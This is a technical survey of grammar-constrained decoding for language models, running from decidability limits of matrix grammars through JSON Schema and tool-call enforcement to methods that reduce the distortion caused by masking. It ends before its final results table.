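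The Ackermann function is Fₙ(n), where F₁, F₂, and so on are a series of functions, each of which grows faster than the one before. Czerwiński and Orlikowski start with F₁(n) = 2n and compute each later function at n by applying the previous function n times, beginning with 1. This makes F₂(n) equal to 2ⁿ and F₃(n) a tower of n twos, in which each two is the exponent of the one below. The Ackermann function's value is 16 for n = 3 and a tower of 65,536 twos for n = 4.

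A matrix grammar can simulate any Petri net, so testing matrix grammars for emptiness is just as hard. Computing exact masks is also as hard, by the argument with aL ∪ {b}. Therefore no general decoder for matrix grammars can be fast in the worst case.

The worst case needs large grammars, but a bank would use one fixed grammar for many texts, so the number of counters need not grow with the prefix. At most n nonterminals at a time can contribute to the first n characters, so a finite machine can track those and only the rest need counters. For d counters and a finite machine, the known upper bound is at the level of F_d. *Improving Reachability in Vector Addition Systems through Pumpability* (Chen, Fu and Zheng, 2026) lowered it to F_(d−2) for larger systems without a finite machine, and showed that polynomial memory is enough for four counters. Czerwiński and Orlikowski proved that even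 18 counters with a finite machine can require time that grows like F₃, so a fixed number of counters can still be too many.

Many useful grammars don't have this problem. The grammar for aⁿbⁿcⁿ never has more than three nonterminals in its string, and the copy grammar never has more than two. Without the terminals, their nets have finitely many arrangements, even after the decoder adds text positions, so an ordinary search can check them all. A decoder that accepted only matrix grammars with a fixed limit on nonterminals in the string would therefore be realistic to build.

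A Petri net can also serve as the control itself. Dassow and Turaev (2009), in *Petri Net Controlled Grammars*, attach productions to the transitions of a net, so that a derivation can apply a production only when the matching transition can fire. One of their nets moves a single marker around so that the two halves of ww grow in step. Another lets the second half fall behind the first, so the grammar generates every w followed by any rearrangement of its letters. Such grammars are no more powerful than matrix grammars with erasing productions, so their masks remain computable.

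### Why appearance checking rules out a general method

No program can decide emptiness for all grammars with appearance checking, even without erasing productions. No program can compute exact masks for all of them either, because if L is the language of such a grammar, the first mask for aL ∪ {b} would allow a exactly when L is nonempty.

Some such grammars are still easy to enforce. The language of all strings of a's whose length is a power of two needs appearance checking in a matrix grammar, but its mask is easy to compute. Any string of a's can be extended to reach the next power of two, so the decoder always allows another a. It counts the letters and allows the text to end only when the count is a power of two.

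For other languages, even a single fixed grammar can lack a computable mask. Rosenkrantz's theorem about tails provides an example. Some non-erasing grammar with appearance checking generates a string x followed by d and some number of c's exactly when x describes a computer program that eventually halts. We can add all strings xe to its language, where x is any string over the alphabet of the descriptions and e is a new letter. After the model writes x, the letter e always completes a valid text, so x is a viable prefix. The letter d leads to a valid text only if the program described by x halts. Computing the exact mask for this grammar would therefore solve the halting problem.

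A program can still check any finished text of this language, because the text's length limits the intermediate strings of the derivation. An unfinished text provides no such limit, because the rest of it could have any length.

### Weaker guarantees

A decoder for grammars with appearance checking has to give up something, such as all texts above a maximum length. If the grammar also has no erasing productions, a program can check each of the finitely many continuations of a prefix. The decoder then has to block prefixes that only a longer text would complete. For example, if the valid texts are strings of a's whose length is a power of two, and the limit is 1,000 letters, it has to block the 513th a because the next valid length is 1,024. The search can also be enormous, because 100 possible characters and 20 remaining positions give 10⁴⁰ continuations of full length.

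If the grammar has erasing productions, the derivation of a short text can pass through strings of any length. The decoder must therefore limit the number of derivation steps as well as the length of the text. The step limit excludes short texts that have only long derivations.

The decoder can instead ignore the control, compute a looser mask from the context-free productions alone, and check the finished text against the full grammar. This mask never blocks a valid text, but it no longer guarantees that the prefix is viable. In the example of aⁿbⁿcⁿ, no valid continuation exists once the model writes a c after aab, but the decoder detects this only when it checks the finished text. It can try again, but nothing guarantees that any attempt will succeed. The final check can also be slow, because finding a derivation may take exponential time even if verifying one is quick.

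A decoder can instead start with one complete, verified text, a method that *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* calls accepting-path decoding. At each step, the decoder follows that text unless the model ranks another token higher and a search finds a verified completion for that token. The output is always valid and within the length budget because the decoder always has a verified ending to fall back on. However, it may reject a token the model ranks higher only because the search did not find a completion in time.

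In principle this also works for grammars with appearance checking. A program can list the valid texts of such a grammar, so it eventually finds a completion for every viable prefix. Searching the list can never show that a prefix has no completion, because a later text might complete it. The decoder can therefore allow only tokens confirmed to be valid, but it must block some tokens before their validity has been determined.

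The same paper describes a way to run fewer tests, which would help when each test takes a lot of computation. If the decoder always picks the most probable token, the model can first generate text without a mask. A checker then looks for the first token that the mask would have blocked, and the model regenerates the text from that point with the mask on. The output is the same as if every step had been masked, as long as the model's scores are the same in both runs and ties always break the same way.

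### Copying an account number

The bank's third rule requires "confirm" to repeat "to". If account numbers may have any length, no context-free grammar can express this rule. The mask is still easy to compute, because the value of "to" is already in the text when the model reaches "confirm".

Suppose the model has written the following:

```
{"to": "ACC-4471", "confirm": "ACC-44
```

The decoder keeps a pointer to its position in the first value, where 71 remains. It allows the tokens 7 and 71, and a single token that combines 71 with the closing quotation mark. It blocks 8 and a quotation mark directly after 44. After each token, it moves the pointer forward by the number of characters copied. This mask is exact for the copied value because every allowed token leaves a remainder that single characters can complete, and every blocked token would create a mismatch that later text cannot repair.

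JSON allows the same character to be written either directly or as an escape code. A pointer that compares spellings blocks the escaped form, so it excludes some texts in which the two values are equal. This makes no practical difference for account numbers.

A fixed length would make the rule regular, but the grammar could be very large. If account numbers consist of ACC- and four digits, a finite-state machine has to distinguish 10,000 possible values when "confirm" begins. With 20 digits, it has to distinguish 10²⁰. The pointer doesn't need a separate state for each value because it reads the value from the text.

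The copy language is even easier to enforce, because nothing marks where the second copy begins. Any string u can still be extended to uu, so the decoder never blocks a letter and only has to compare the two halves before it allows the string to end. A language's place in the hierarchy of grammars therefore poorly predicts how much computation its mask needs. The impossibility results concern programs that must handle every grammar in a family or, in the halting example, a language built to be difficult.

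### Working systems that go beyond a fixed grammar

No published decoder appears to take matrix or programmed grammars as input. The closest working systems use context-free or simpler grammars but build parts of them from information that becomes available later.

In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning*, Geng and colleagues used grammars that depend on the input. To draw the syntax tree of a sentence, for example, the model must reproduce the words in order and add only labels and brackets. A grammar made for each sentence can ensure that the brackets balance and that the tree contains the right words, whereas a single grammar for all sentences can ensure only that the brackets balance. Of the 14 language tasks that Geng and colleagues describe, 13 need a grammar that depends on the input.

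The decoder built by Geng and colleagues uses a parser that Krasimir Angelov presented in *Incremental parsing with parallel multiple context-free grammars* (2009). Unlike context-free grammars, these grammars can insert the same derived string in several places, so they can generate the copy language. Geng and colleagues nevertheless restricted themselves to context-free grammars to keep the task tractable.

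*Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (Štulc and Drchal, 2026) uses a pointer similar to the one for account numbers. The task is to mark passages in a text, such as people's names. The model repeats the whole text and inserts tags around the passages. At each step, the decoder allows only tokens that continue the original text or belong to a valid tag, and it lets the model stop only after copying everything. Once the input is known, the permitted outputs form a regular language, so a machine with four states and a pointer is enough to enforce the constraint.

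Štulc and Drchal tested the method on six datasets with six models. Of 255,312 constrained outputs, 56 (0.022%) failed to reproduce the text, always because a model ran out of tokens or never finished its reasoning. Without the mask, the models changed the text in 34.6% of outputs from the same prompts. The mask had no measurable effect on speed (19.5 tokens per second with it, 19.4 without).

The same experiments also tested a more common approach, in which the model lists the passages in JSON and quotes some surrounding text for each one. For 8.5% of the passages, the quoted text did not occur in the input. The figure was 9.2% when XGrammar enforced the JSON format, so a fixed grammar did not make the copying more accurate.

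Exact copying did not ensure that the model chose the right passages. The JSON approach was more accurate on four of the six datasets, and the two approaches were about equal on the others. When the tagging models correctly marked the boundaries of an organisation's name in a set of news articles, they labelled it as a place 31.7% of the time.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, go further and change the grammar while the model is writing. Their system, GPROJ, prevents what they call ghost references, which are names that fit the syntax but refer to nothing, such as a variable the program never declared. It works in the following way:

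1. A skeleton divides the program into holes, each of which expects a certain kind of content.
2. When the model has filled a hole with a declaration, GPROJ adds the new name to a list of available names.
3. When a later hole needs a name, GPROJ writes a small grammar whose alternatives are the suitable names on the list.
4. XGrammar turns this grammar into a mask, and the model chooses among the names.

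The list comes from the database's tables and columns for database queries, and from the branches that currently exist for the version control tool git. In a JSON format with declarations and references, GPROJ can guarantee that every reference matches a declaration, which is the same kind of dependency as the bank's third rule.

A matrix grammar's control selects from a fixed list of productions, whereas GPROJ creates new ones as the text grows. Zhang and colleagues proved that creating new productions is necessary if names can have any length. Suppose a decoder could switch only between finitely many prepared lists of names. Programs can declare infinitely many different sets of names, so two sets would have to share a list. For at least one of the two sets, the decoder would then offer an undeclared name or block a declared one.

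The clearest test compared an open slot that accepts any identifier with a slot limited to available names, using the same model, prompt and surrounding grammar. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, all 90 database queries with the open slot named a column that did not exist. With the limited slot, all 90 returned the correct result. In TileLang, a language for programming graphics processors, the share of programs that compiled rose from 0% to 75% over 12 runs. The open slot is an unusually weak baseline, though, because the same model does much better when it writes whole queries freely. Zhang and colleagues also compared the mask with other remedies on 60 queries:

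| Method | Correct results | Nonexistent columns | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 70.0% | 11 | 22.9 |
| Legal columns listed in the prompt | 93.3% | 4 | 17.2 |
| Up to four retries | 90.0% | 5 | 40.0 |
| Mask limited to the table's columns | 100% | 0 | 6.6 |

The masked model also worked from a prepared query fragment for the right table, which probably accounts for part of its lead. Larger models make the same kind of mistake in unfamiliar languages. The 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash used function names from a related language in all eight of its first attempts at TileLang. With the mask, none of its 20 programs contained an invalid name. GPROJ generated 10.6% to 17.8% fewer tokens per second than XGrammar alone.

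The guarantee covers only names and fixed properties of the things they refer to, such as type. Zhang and colleagues exclude from it the correctness of values, termination, and anything that changes while the program runs. A model can still pick the wrong name from the list.

GPROJ does not check whether the whole program can still be completed validly. The skeleton may require a reference before the program has declared anything, which leaves the list of available names empty. An exact mask would have blocked the text that led to this point. GPROJ instead falls back to the open slot and gives up the guarantee for that hole. It also reports the empty list before the model writes a name, so that an earlier stage can add the missing declaration.

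## What is guaranteed for formats, schemas and tool calls

Commercial services offer a simpler guarantee than GPROJ. A developer supplies a schema or a list of tools, and the service turns it into a grammar before the model starts writing. Depending on the grammar, the decoder can guarantee that the text parses, matches a schema, or is a permitted tool call. These guarantees hold only if the mask is sound and the model finishes the text.

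### Format

With a grammar for JSON, every finished text parses. Brackets match, strings end with a quotation mark, and no comma is missing. The grammar also prevents the model from putting code-block markers around the data, which Claude Haiku 4.5 did in all its first replies in Verma's test.

Valid JSON can still have fields that are missing, repeated or of the wrong type. `{}`, `{"amount": "lots"}` and `{"amount": 200, "amount": 900}` are all valid, and many parsers keep only the last value when a field name is repeated. OpenAI introduced a JSON mode in 2023 that ensures valid JSON. Its current guide, *Structured Outputs*, recommends a newer feature instead, because JSON mode doesn't ensure that the output follows a schema.

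### Turning a schema into a grammar

The bank's first rule requires the right fields with values of the right types. In JSON Schema, the usual notation for such declarations, the rule looks like this:

```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "to": {"type": "string"},
   "confirm": {"type": "string"},
   "amount": {"type": "integer"}},
 "required": ["to", "confirm", "amount"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
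```

The last line forbids fields that the schema does not list. If the fields always come in this order, a single production is enough, with STRING and INTEGER as terminals:

T → { "to": STRING, "confirm": STRING, "amount": INTEGER }

After the opening brace, the mask allows only the field name "to", so the model cannot name the field "recipient". After "amount" and its colon, the mask allows a digit or a minus sign but no quotation mark, so the value cannot be the string "200". Every finished text therefore satisfies rule 1, but a request to send −200 euros to an account called "hello" satisfies it too.

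A tighter schema can require account numbers to match the pattern ACC- followed by four digits, and amounts to be whole numbers from 1 to 500. An amount is then a one- or two-digit number that doesn't start with 0, a three-digit number that starts with 1 to 4, or 500. After 50, the mask allows another 0 or the end of the number, while after 60 it allows no further digit. But if the customer asks for 2,000 euros and the model starts to write 2000, the mask blocks the last zero, and the request may be sent for 200 euros.

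These productions also exclude some texts that the schema permits. They fix the order of the fields, although JSON objects have no fixed order, and they reject 5e2, which JSON Schema accepts as the integer 500. Excluding 5e2 hardly matters. Allowing any field order requires a very large grammar, because the grammar has to distinguish every set of fields the model may already have written. With 20 required fields, there are about a million such sets.

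The table shows how a grammar can express other common features. The counts come from *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), which collected about 10,000 schemas from real software. The last column gives the number of engines that supported each feature around the end of 2024, out of six: LLGuidance, llama.cpp, Outlines, XGrammar, and the services of OpenAI and Google.

| Feature | Schemas using it | Form in a grammar | Cost | Engines |
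|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 7,473 | fixed order, or a record of the fields written so far | none, or up to 2ⁿ states for n fields | 5 |
| Array items | 4,703 | a nonterminal for the type of item | small | 6 |
| Fixed value list | 3,898 | one alternative per value | grows with the list | 6 |
| Text pattern | 1,829 | finite-state machine | usually small | 4 |
| Exactly one of several schemas | 1,437 | alternatives without their overlaps | can be exponential | 0 |
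| Text length limit | 1,388 | a counter | grows with the limit | 3 |
| Integer range | 1,217 | cases by number of digits | small | 3 |
| Unique items | 117 | a record of the values used | 2ⁿ states for a list of n values; otherwise impossible | 0 |
| Conditional fields | 63 | one alternative per case | can double with each condition | 0 |

Most of the unsupported features could be supported in principle. A schema that does not refer to itself usually limits how deeply the text can nest, so a finite-state machine can recognise the texts it allows. These texts form a regular language, and regular languages are closed under intersection and complement, so a machine can also enforce "exactly one of these schemas" or "not this schema", although it may be enormous. Recursion need not prevent this, because JSON's brackets show where each level begins and ends, and languages of this kind are also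 closed under both operations.

A grammar can require unique items when the values come from a fixed list, because it can record which ones the model has used. No context-free grammar can do this for values of any length, since it cannot even require three strings of a's to have three different lengths. A decoder would have to compare each item with the earlier ones as the model writes, much as the pointer does for account numbers.

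Length limits are easy to express but used to be slow, because a simple implementation prepares a separate mask for every possible count. XGrammar-2 (Li et al.) merges the nearly identical states for these counts and keeps the count separately. On a collection of about 11,000 schemas, this reduced preparation time from 535 to 5 milliseconds.

### When an engine drops part of a schema

An engine that does not support a schema keyword can reject the schema or ignore the keyword. If it ignores the keyword, its mask can enforce the resulting grammar exactly and still allow text that breaks the schema.

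Geng and colleagues measured both behaviours by counting how many schemas each engine accepted and how many of the accepted ones led to valid output. They ran the four open-source engines with a small Llama model. On 1,707 function signatures, which are short and simple, all six systems accepted 86% to 100% of the schemas, and 93% to 100% of those led to valid output. GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields were much harder. XGrammar accepted 69% of them, but only 41% of those led to valid output. OpenAI's service accepted 9%, and all of those led to valid output. Each run had 40 seconds to prepare the grammar and 40 to generate the text, so some failures were timeouts.

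The official JSON Schema test suite shows the same contrast without involving a model. It pairs schemas with valid and invalid texts, grouped by feature into 43 usable categories. XGrammar accepted at least one invalid text in 38 categories and rejected schemas in 3. LLGuidance, the engine behind Guidance, accepted at least one invalid text in 1 category and rejected schemas in 25.

XGrammar has changed a great deal since then, and in the August 2026 comparison described earlier it handled every sample from 1,000 schemas correctly. Services still differ in how they treat unsupported keywords. The company behind Outlines, dottxt, rejects a request if the schema contains one and names the keyword in the error message, according to its *Supported JSON Schema Features*. Databricks' *Structured outputs* states that its model services do not enforce length or size limits, including maxLength. A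 developer who relies on such a limit has to check the finished text.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google guarantee

OpenAI launched its schema guarantee in August 2024. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports a score of 100% for schema adherence in OpenAI's own evaluation. The guarantee applies to ordinary replies and, if the developer sets the option "strict" to true, to tool calls. In exchange, developers had to use a narrower schema language. The developer Willison noted at the launch, in *OpenAI structured outputs*, that every object had to list all its fields as required and forbid any others.

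Anthropic followed with a public beta in November 2025 and general availability in February 2026, according to *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). In strict mode, the tool's name is always valid and its input always follows the schema. Anthropic's documentation, *Strict tool use*, attributes this guarantee to grammar-constrained sampling and limits it to a subset of JSON Schema. The toolsets for operating a computer and a web browser do not support strict mode, and Anthropic rejects requests that combine them.

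Google's Gemini covered the fewest schemas in the JSONSchemaBench tests. It accepted 8% of the simpler GitHub schemas, compared with 30% for OpenAI, and produced valid output for 88% of those it accepted. These figures date from around the end of 2024.

Such guarantees have exceptions. If the model declines an unsafe request, OpenAI returns a separate refusal field that a program can detect. A reply cut off at its token limit may not parse.

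Exceptions seem to be common on difficult inputs. In a small test with 115 meeting transcripts, Singh and colleagues passed the schema to the provider for enforcement instead of only including it in the prompt. The share of valid replies rose from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 77.3% to 86.9% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. They do not explain the remaining failures. Some may be due to the limit of 2,048 output tokens, and others to unsupported schema features.

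### Tool calls

A grammar for tool calls has one alternative per tool, containing the tool's name and the grammar for its arguments. Every call therefore uses the name of a tool in the grammar, with arguments that fit that tool. The bank's assistant cannot call "refund" if no such tool exists, and it cannot pass an amount to the login tool.

Models often write ordinary text before or between calls, which complicates the grammar. XGrammar-2 lets the model write freely while a finite-state machine checks the output for tags that open a call. Once the model completes a tag, the decoder enforces the argument grammar for that tool, then returns to free text when the arguments are complete. A standard grammar can describe the same behaviour, but it becomes unwieldy. With 100 tags, it took 15.5 seconds to prepare, compared with 2.0 seconds for XGrammar-2's dedicated construct.

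When the tool list changes between requests, XGrammar-2 avoids most of the preparation by reusing shared grammar parts. Li and colleagues drew random sets of 500 tools from a pool of 1,908 and found that no complete grammar recurred, but 95.6% of the grammar parts did. XGrammar-2 prepares a typical set of tools in about 10 milliseconds, whereas the original XGrammar needed more than a second.

Order rules such as "login before transfer" also compile to a context-free grammar, but only for calls within one text. In a typical conversation, the model writes a call and stops, a program carries it out, and the model starts a new text with the result in its prompt. The grammar applies to each text separately, so it can't take earlier calls into account. Strict modes such as Anthropic's cover tool names and inputs, not the order of calls, so the application has to keep track of the order. A banking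 application could offer only the login tool at first and add the transfer tool once the login has succeeded.

Another option is to check each call after the model has written it. In *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees*, Cheang, Hulette and colleagues (2026) use temporal logic to write rules for the order of an agent's calls. One rule forbids the agent from testing the same candidate twice unless its examples have changed in between, and another makes it return a result once its time is up. If a proposed call breaks a rule, the program rejects it and asks the model again.

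The list of tools also has to include the option of calling none. Without it, the mask forces the model to pick a tool for every request, even when none fits. Even with the option, small models use it less often than they should. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters in English and Korean, using 200 requests that one of ten tools could serve and 200 that none could. The constrained models had to choose one of the ten names or "None". Compared with free generation, they picked the right tool more often in all six combinations of model and language, but in four of them they correctly declined less often, by up to 29.5 percentage points.

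An earlier test in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) found the same pattern. Restricting the names raised one model's correct tool selection from 49.5% to 78.1% on one benchmark, but lowered a different model's reliability score from 83.6% to 60.9% on another. The list of allowed names again included "None".

### What a closed list protects against

A tool grammar provides a narrow safety guarantee. If the mask is sound, the probability of a call to an unlisted tool is zero, whatever the model, prompt or temperature. This holds even if an attacker hides instructions in a web page that the assistant reads, because the decoder applies the mask after the model computes its scores. The protection also requires the program to execute only the calls it parses from the constrained text.

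The same reasoning applies to fields. An account number of the form ACC- plus four digits has 10,000 possible values, so the field can carry at most 13.3 bits of information, too little for a database command, a script or a passage from the customer's correspondence. If the bank adds a payment note field with the type "string", that field lacks this protection, since almost any text is a valid string.

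An attacker's account number fits the pattern as well as Anna's does. The bank could restrict the field to recipients the customer has saved, which would make it impossible to pay anyone else. A payment could still go to the wrong saved recipient, and the grammar does not determine who may authorise it. A closed list of actions also offers little protection if one of them is very broad, such as a tool that can click anywhere on a screen and so do nearly anything the user can.

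### Valid calls with wrong content

Several tests from 2026 measured both the form and the content of structured output, with and without enforcement. Li and colleagues tested Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark that compares a model's tool calls with reference answers. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested one 1.5-billion-parameter model on 200 meeting-scheduling requests and three models on a larger set of short reasoning problems.

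| Test | Valid, not enforced | Valid, enforced | Correct, not enforced | Correct, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, BFCL | 22–67% | 100% | 6–59% | 33–86% |
| Chavan, 14 tasks (XGrammar) | 79–100% | 100% | 77–100% | 94–100% |
| Ray, meetings | 100% | 100% | 91.5% | 48.0% |
| Ray, reasoning problems | 61.5% | 100% | 19.7% | 11.0% |

Enforcement made every output valid in all four tests. It improved correctness mainly where the model's answer had the right content but the wrong form. In Chavan's receipt task, two models wrote prices as text, such as "4.98" or "$4.98", where the schema required a number. Under the mask they wrote the number 4.98, and their score on the task rose from 0 to 100%. Chavan's overall percentages are rough, since each of the 14 tasks counts for about seven percentage points.

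Other errors remained because the schema allowed them. One task required a web search and then an e-mail, but the smallest model called only the search tool. The schema required at least one call, so the reply was valid. Another model made both calls, but the text of its e-mail was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

In Ray's meeting test, the model returned valid objects with and without enforcement, so all the errors were in the content. The model got 183 of the 200 meetings right without enforcement but only 96 with it, and all 104 errors with enforcement included a wrong duration. In one case the user asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, and the model entered 180 minutes, which any calendar program would have accepted. The test covered only one model and one task, and enforcement doesn't usually do this much damage.

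In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), enforcing a schema had little effect on the accuracy of tool calls. Llama and Mistral models that already produced valid calls every time were exactly as accurate with a schema as without one. For Qwen3-8B, the share of valid calls rose by 15.5 percentage points but the share of correct calls rose by only 5.5, so most of the calls that enforcement made valid were still wrong.

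Wrong tool calls often look plausible. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) describes calls that satisfied their schema but failed on the BFCL benchmark. In one, the model picked a value from the permitted list, but not the expected one. In another, it left out a city the user had mentioned, because the schema marked the field as optional.

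The models in these tests are far smaller than those most people use, but larger models have the same problem when extracting data. In the prompt-only tests by Singh and colleagues, the best score for correct values fell from 83.0% on ordinary text to 67.2% on scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts, which are much longer. In one transcript, participants described a target market aged 15 to 35, and a model entered "25 to 35". Even on ordinary text, no model got every field right in more than 52.6% of the records.

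A second model can catch some of these errors before a program acts on the call. The simulator in *Gecko* (2026) first checks the arguments against the schema, which finds every error of form. It then uses a helper model to check whether each value makes sense for the task, for example whether a stock symbol field contains a symbol rather than "Apple Inc." The helper models accepted all correct arguments and caught 60% to 70% of the wrong values.

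### Grammars learned from examples

A decoder enforces the grammar it is given, including any mistakes, and many specialised languages have no public grammar. Cheang and colleagues found that 23% of the 416 Amazon cloud services they examined accept text in a special-purpose language, such as a query language for log files. They counted at least 59 such languages.

The program Autogrammar has a language model write a grammar, test it on logged queries that the service had accepted or rejected, and revise it. The rejected queries are essential because valid examples alone never show that a grammar allows too much. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that, for this reason, no method can reliably identify context-free languages from valid examples alone.

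Autogrammar's data for Amazon's log query language contained 41,183 logged queries, 1,016 of them invalid. Cheang and colleagues report a precision of 99.9% on queries not seen during learning. Precision here appears to refer to rejections, because a competing method that rejected nearly everything scored 2.5%, the share of invalid queries in the data. If so, almost every query that the learned grammar rejected was invalid, but the grammar caught only 55.5% of the invalid ones. For a second query language, the figures were 100% and 51.4%.

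A mask built from such a grammar would rarely block a valid query, but it would let through about half of the invalid ones. With a time limit of two hours instead of the average of nearly eight, Autogrammar's grammar for the log language caught only 17.6% of invalid queries. Documentation mattered much less than examples. When Autogrammar had only documentation, just 11.3% of the log queries its grammar rejected were actually invalid.

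Even a loose grammar can be useful. Cheang and colleagues had six models write log queries for ten tasks, 100 times each, with up to five attempts per query. They used the learned grammar to check each finished query, rather than as a mask during generation. With this check, significantly more queries ran without errors on eight of the ten tasks, and the learned grammar did at least as well as one that Amazon's engineers maintain by hand. They counted a query as successful if it ran, even if it didn't answer the question.

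## What masking does to the content of the output

A sound mask guarantees that every finished text belongs to the grammar's language, but it doesn't determine which valid text the model writes. Masking still influences the result, because blocking some tokens changes the probability of each valid text.

### The model's distribution conditioned on validity

Suppose a program lets a model write without a mask, discards every invalid text and keeps the rest. The texts it keeps follow the model's distribution conditioned on validity. For every text x in the language L,

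p(x | valid) = p(x) / Σ p(y), summed over all texts y in L

and every other text has probability zero. If the model writes one valid text twice as often as another, the same ratio holds under this distribution. *AdapTrack* (2025) sets this as the goal for constrained decoding: the decoder should enforce the format without changing the ratio between any two valid texts.

Step-by-step masking usually produces a different distribution. Suppose the first token is *a* with probability 0.9 and *b* with probability 0.1. Without a mask, the model completes a valid text with probability 0.01 after *a* and 1 after *b*. The table shows the average counts for 1,000 runs without a mask and compares the valid texts with the output of a masked model.

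| First token | Texts without a mask | Valid ones | Share of valid texts | Share with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 900 | 9 | 8.3% | 90% |
| b | 100 | 100 | 91.7% | 10% |

The mask allows any token that has a valid completion, however unlikely the model is to write that completion, so it allows both first tokens. If the model starts with `a`, the mask forces it onto continuations it would rarely have chosen.

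Let h(w) be the probability that the model, continuing from the prefix w without a mask, ends with a valid text. The conditional distribution for the next token v is then

p(v | w, valid) = p(v | w) · h(wv) / h(w)

In the example, a has weight 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and b has weight 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so b has probability 0.1/0.109, or about 0.92. Masking leaves out the factor h(wv). Alpay and Senturk proved that the distributions with and without this factor agree at a given step exactly when h(wv) is the same for every allowed token. They also showed that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far apart they are, is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the largest h(wv) to the smallest. Here that ratio is 100, so the limit is 4.6, and the actual divergence is 1.9.

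Masking therefore does little harm if all allowed tokens are about equally likely to lead to a valid ending, and more harm if the model tends to break the format after some tokens but not others. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes this as amplifying improbable texts, because the decoder commits to a prefix even if the most probable texts that begin with it are invalid.

Output that follows the conditional distribution is faithful to the model but not necessarily correct. If the model assigns a higher probability to a wrong account number than to the right one, and the grammar allows both, the wrong one is still more likely after conditioning.

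### Grammar-aligned decoding

Discarding invalid texts and trying again gives exactly the conditional distribution. In the example this takes about nine attempts per valid text, but with a strict grammar and long outputs, nearly every attempt can fail.

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) named the problem of sampling from the conditional distribution and proposed an algorithm for it. Its example grammar allows the string 00000 and all 16 strings of five binary digits that start with 1. If a model picks each digit at random, all 17 valid strings should be equally likely. Masking instead produces 00000 half the time, because the first digit is 0 half the time and 00000 is the only valid string that starts with 0. If the prompt asks for a string that ends in 1, masking therefore favours 00000, which is valid but doesn't meet the request.

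Their algorithm, ASAp, learns from the texts it has already generated:

1. It starts by assuming that every viable prefix will end validly, so the first text comes from ordinary masking.
2. It records how much probability the mask removed after each prefix it visited.
3. It lowers its estimate of h for those prefixes and for the shorter prefixes that lead to them, and uses the new estimates for the next text.

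The estimates never fall below the true values, and they approach them as the number of samples grows. In the example with a and b, one text that starts with a could be enough if all the invalid continuations appear at the second token, but real grammars have far more branches. On program synthesis and sentence parsing, Park and colleagues found that the model often assigned a higher probability to texts from ASAp than to texts from masking. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), however, the same experiments show that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge.

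*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) returns to discarding invalid texts, but remembers the prefixes that made them invalid and avoids them in later attempts. This preserves the exact distribution, but in a small test in *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the method still rejected 44% to 62% of its attempts.

### Estimating the chance of a valid ending

Özgü and colleagues estimate h before generation starts. Their program, SHIM, first has the model write 1,000 texts without a mask and checks which are valid. It then trains a small statistical model to predict validity from the candidate token and the states of the lexer and parser, which the decoder tracks anyway. During generation, SHIM multiplies the probability of each allowed token by this prediction. SHIM never unblocks a token, so the format guarantee remains.

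In tests on 14 small grammars with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the average divergence from the conditional distribution was 0.16 with masking and 0.04 with SHIM's simpler version. ASAp, stopped after 100 samples per grammar, did worse than plain masking, at 0.35. It also took 16.6 seconds per text, compared with 3.0 for masking and 2.5 for SHIM. On a full SQL grammar, ASAp needed about 84 minutes per text. SHIM came closer to the conditional distribution than masking on three of four SQL queries, but four queries are too few to settle how well it works on larger grammars. These tests measured faithfulness to the model and did not check whether the answers were right.

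Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) did measure accuracy in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*. They use sequential Monte Carlo, which builds several candidate texts in parallel, gives each a weight, and regularly replaces low-weight candidates with copies of higher-weight ones. With enough candidates, the results approach the conditional distribution. To reduce the number of candidates needed, the decoder estimates h with a simpler probabilistic model trained to imitate the language model, and it blocks tokens that cannot lead to a valid ending within the token budget.

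The gains in accuracy were small. With 16 candidates, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model made 71.6% of function calls correctly, compared with 69.7% when ordinary masking proposed the tokens. On SQL with eight candidates, the figures were 69.1% and 67.2%. Blocking tokens that would exceed the budget, without estimating h, reached 69.0% on SQL, so nearly all of that gain came from texts that finished within the budget. With only one candidate, the estimates lowered SQL accuracy from 59.8% to 56.2%. The estimates also made generation 3 to 10 times slower, depending on the size of the helper model.

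### GrammarRL

The sampling methods leave the language model unchanged and correct its output each time. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model to work well under a given grammar. In the paper's example, the model would describe a success as "great" or "huge", but the grammar allows neither word. The most probable word left is "real", and the model continues with "real disaster". A less probable word, "major", would have led to "major success".

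GrammarRL needs task inputs but no correct answers. For each input, the model generates three texts at random under the mask, and beam search adds a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each text by how probable it is given the input and by how well the copy can reconstruct the input from it. The second score penalises fluent but generic outputs that lose information. Training makes texts that score above the others in their group more probable, and it penalises large departures from the original model. After training, the model generates with ordinary masking and always takes the most probable allowed token, so each request takes no more computation than before.

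Tuccio and colleagues tested Llama models of three sizes on translating English into written labels for signs, sorting research abstracts by field, and finding names in news text. The scores below are out of 100, and each task uses a different standard measure. The first two columns show the original model under the mask.

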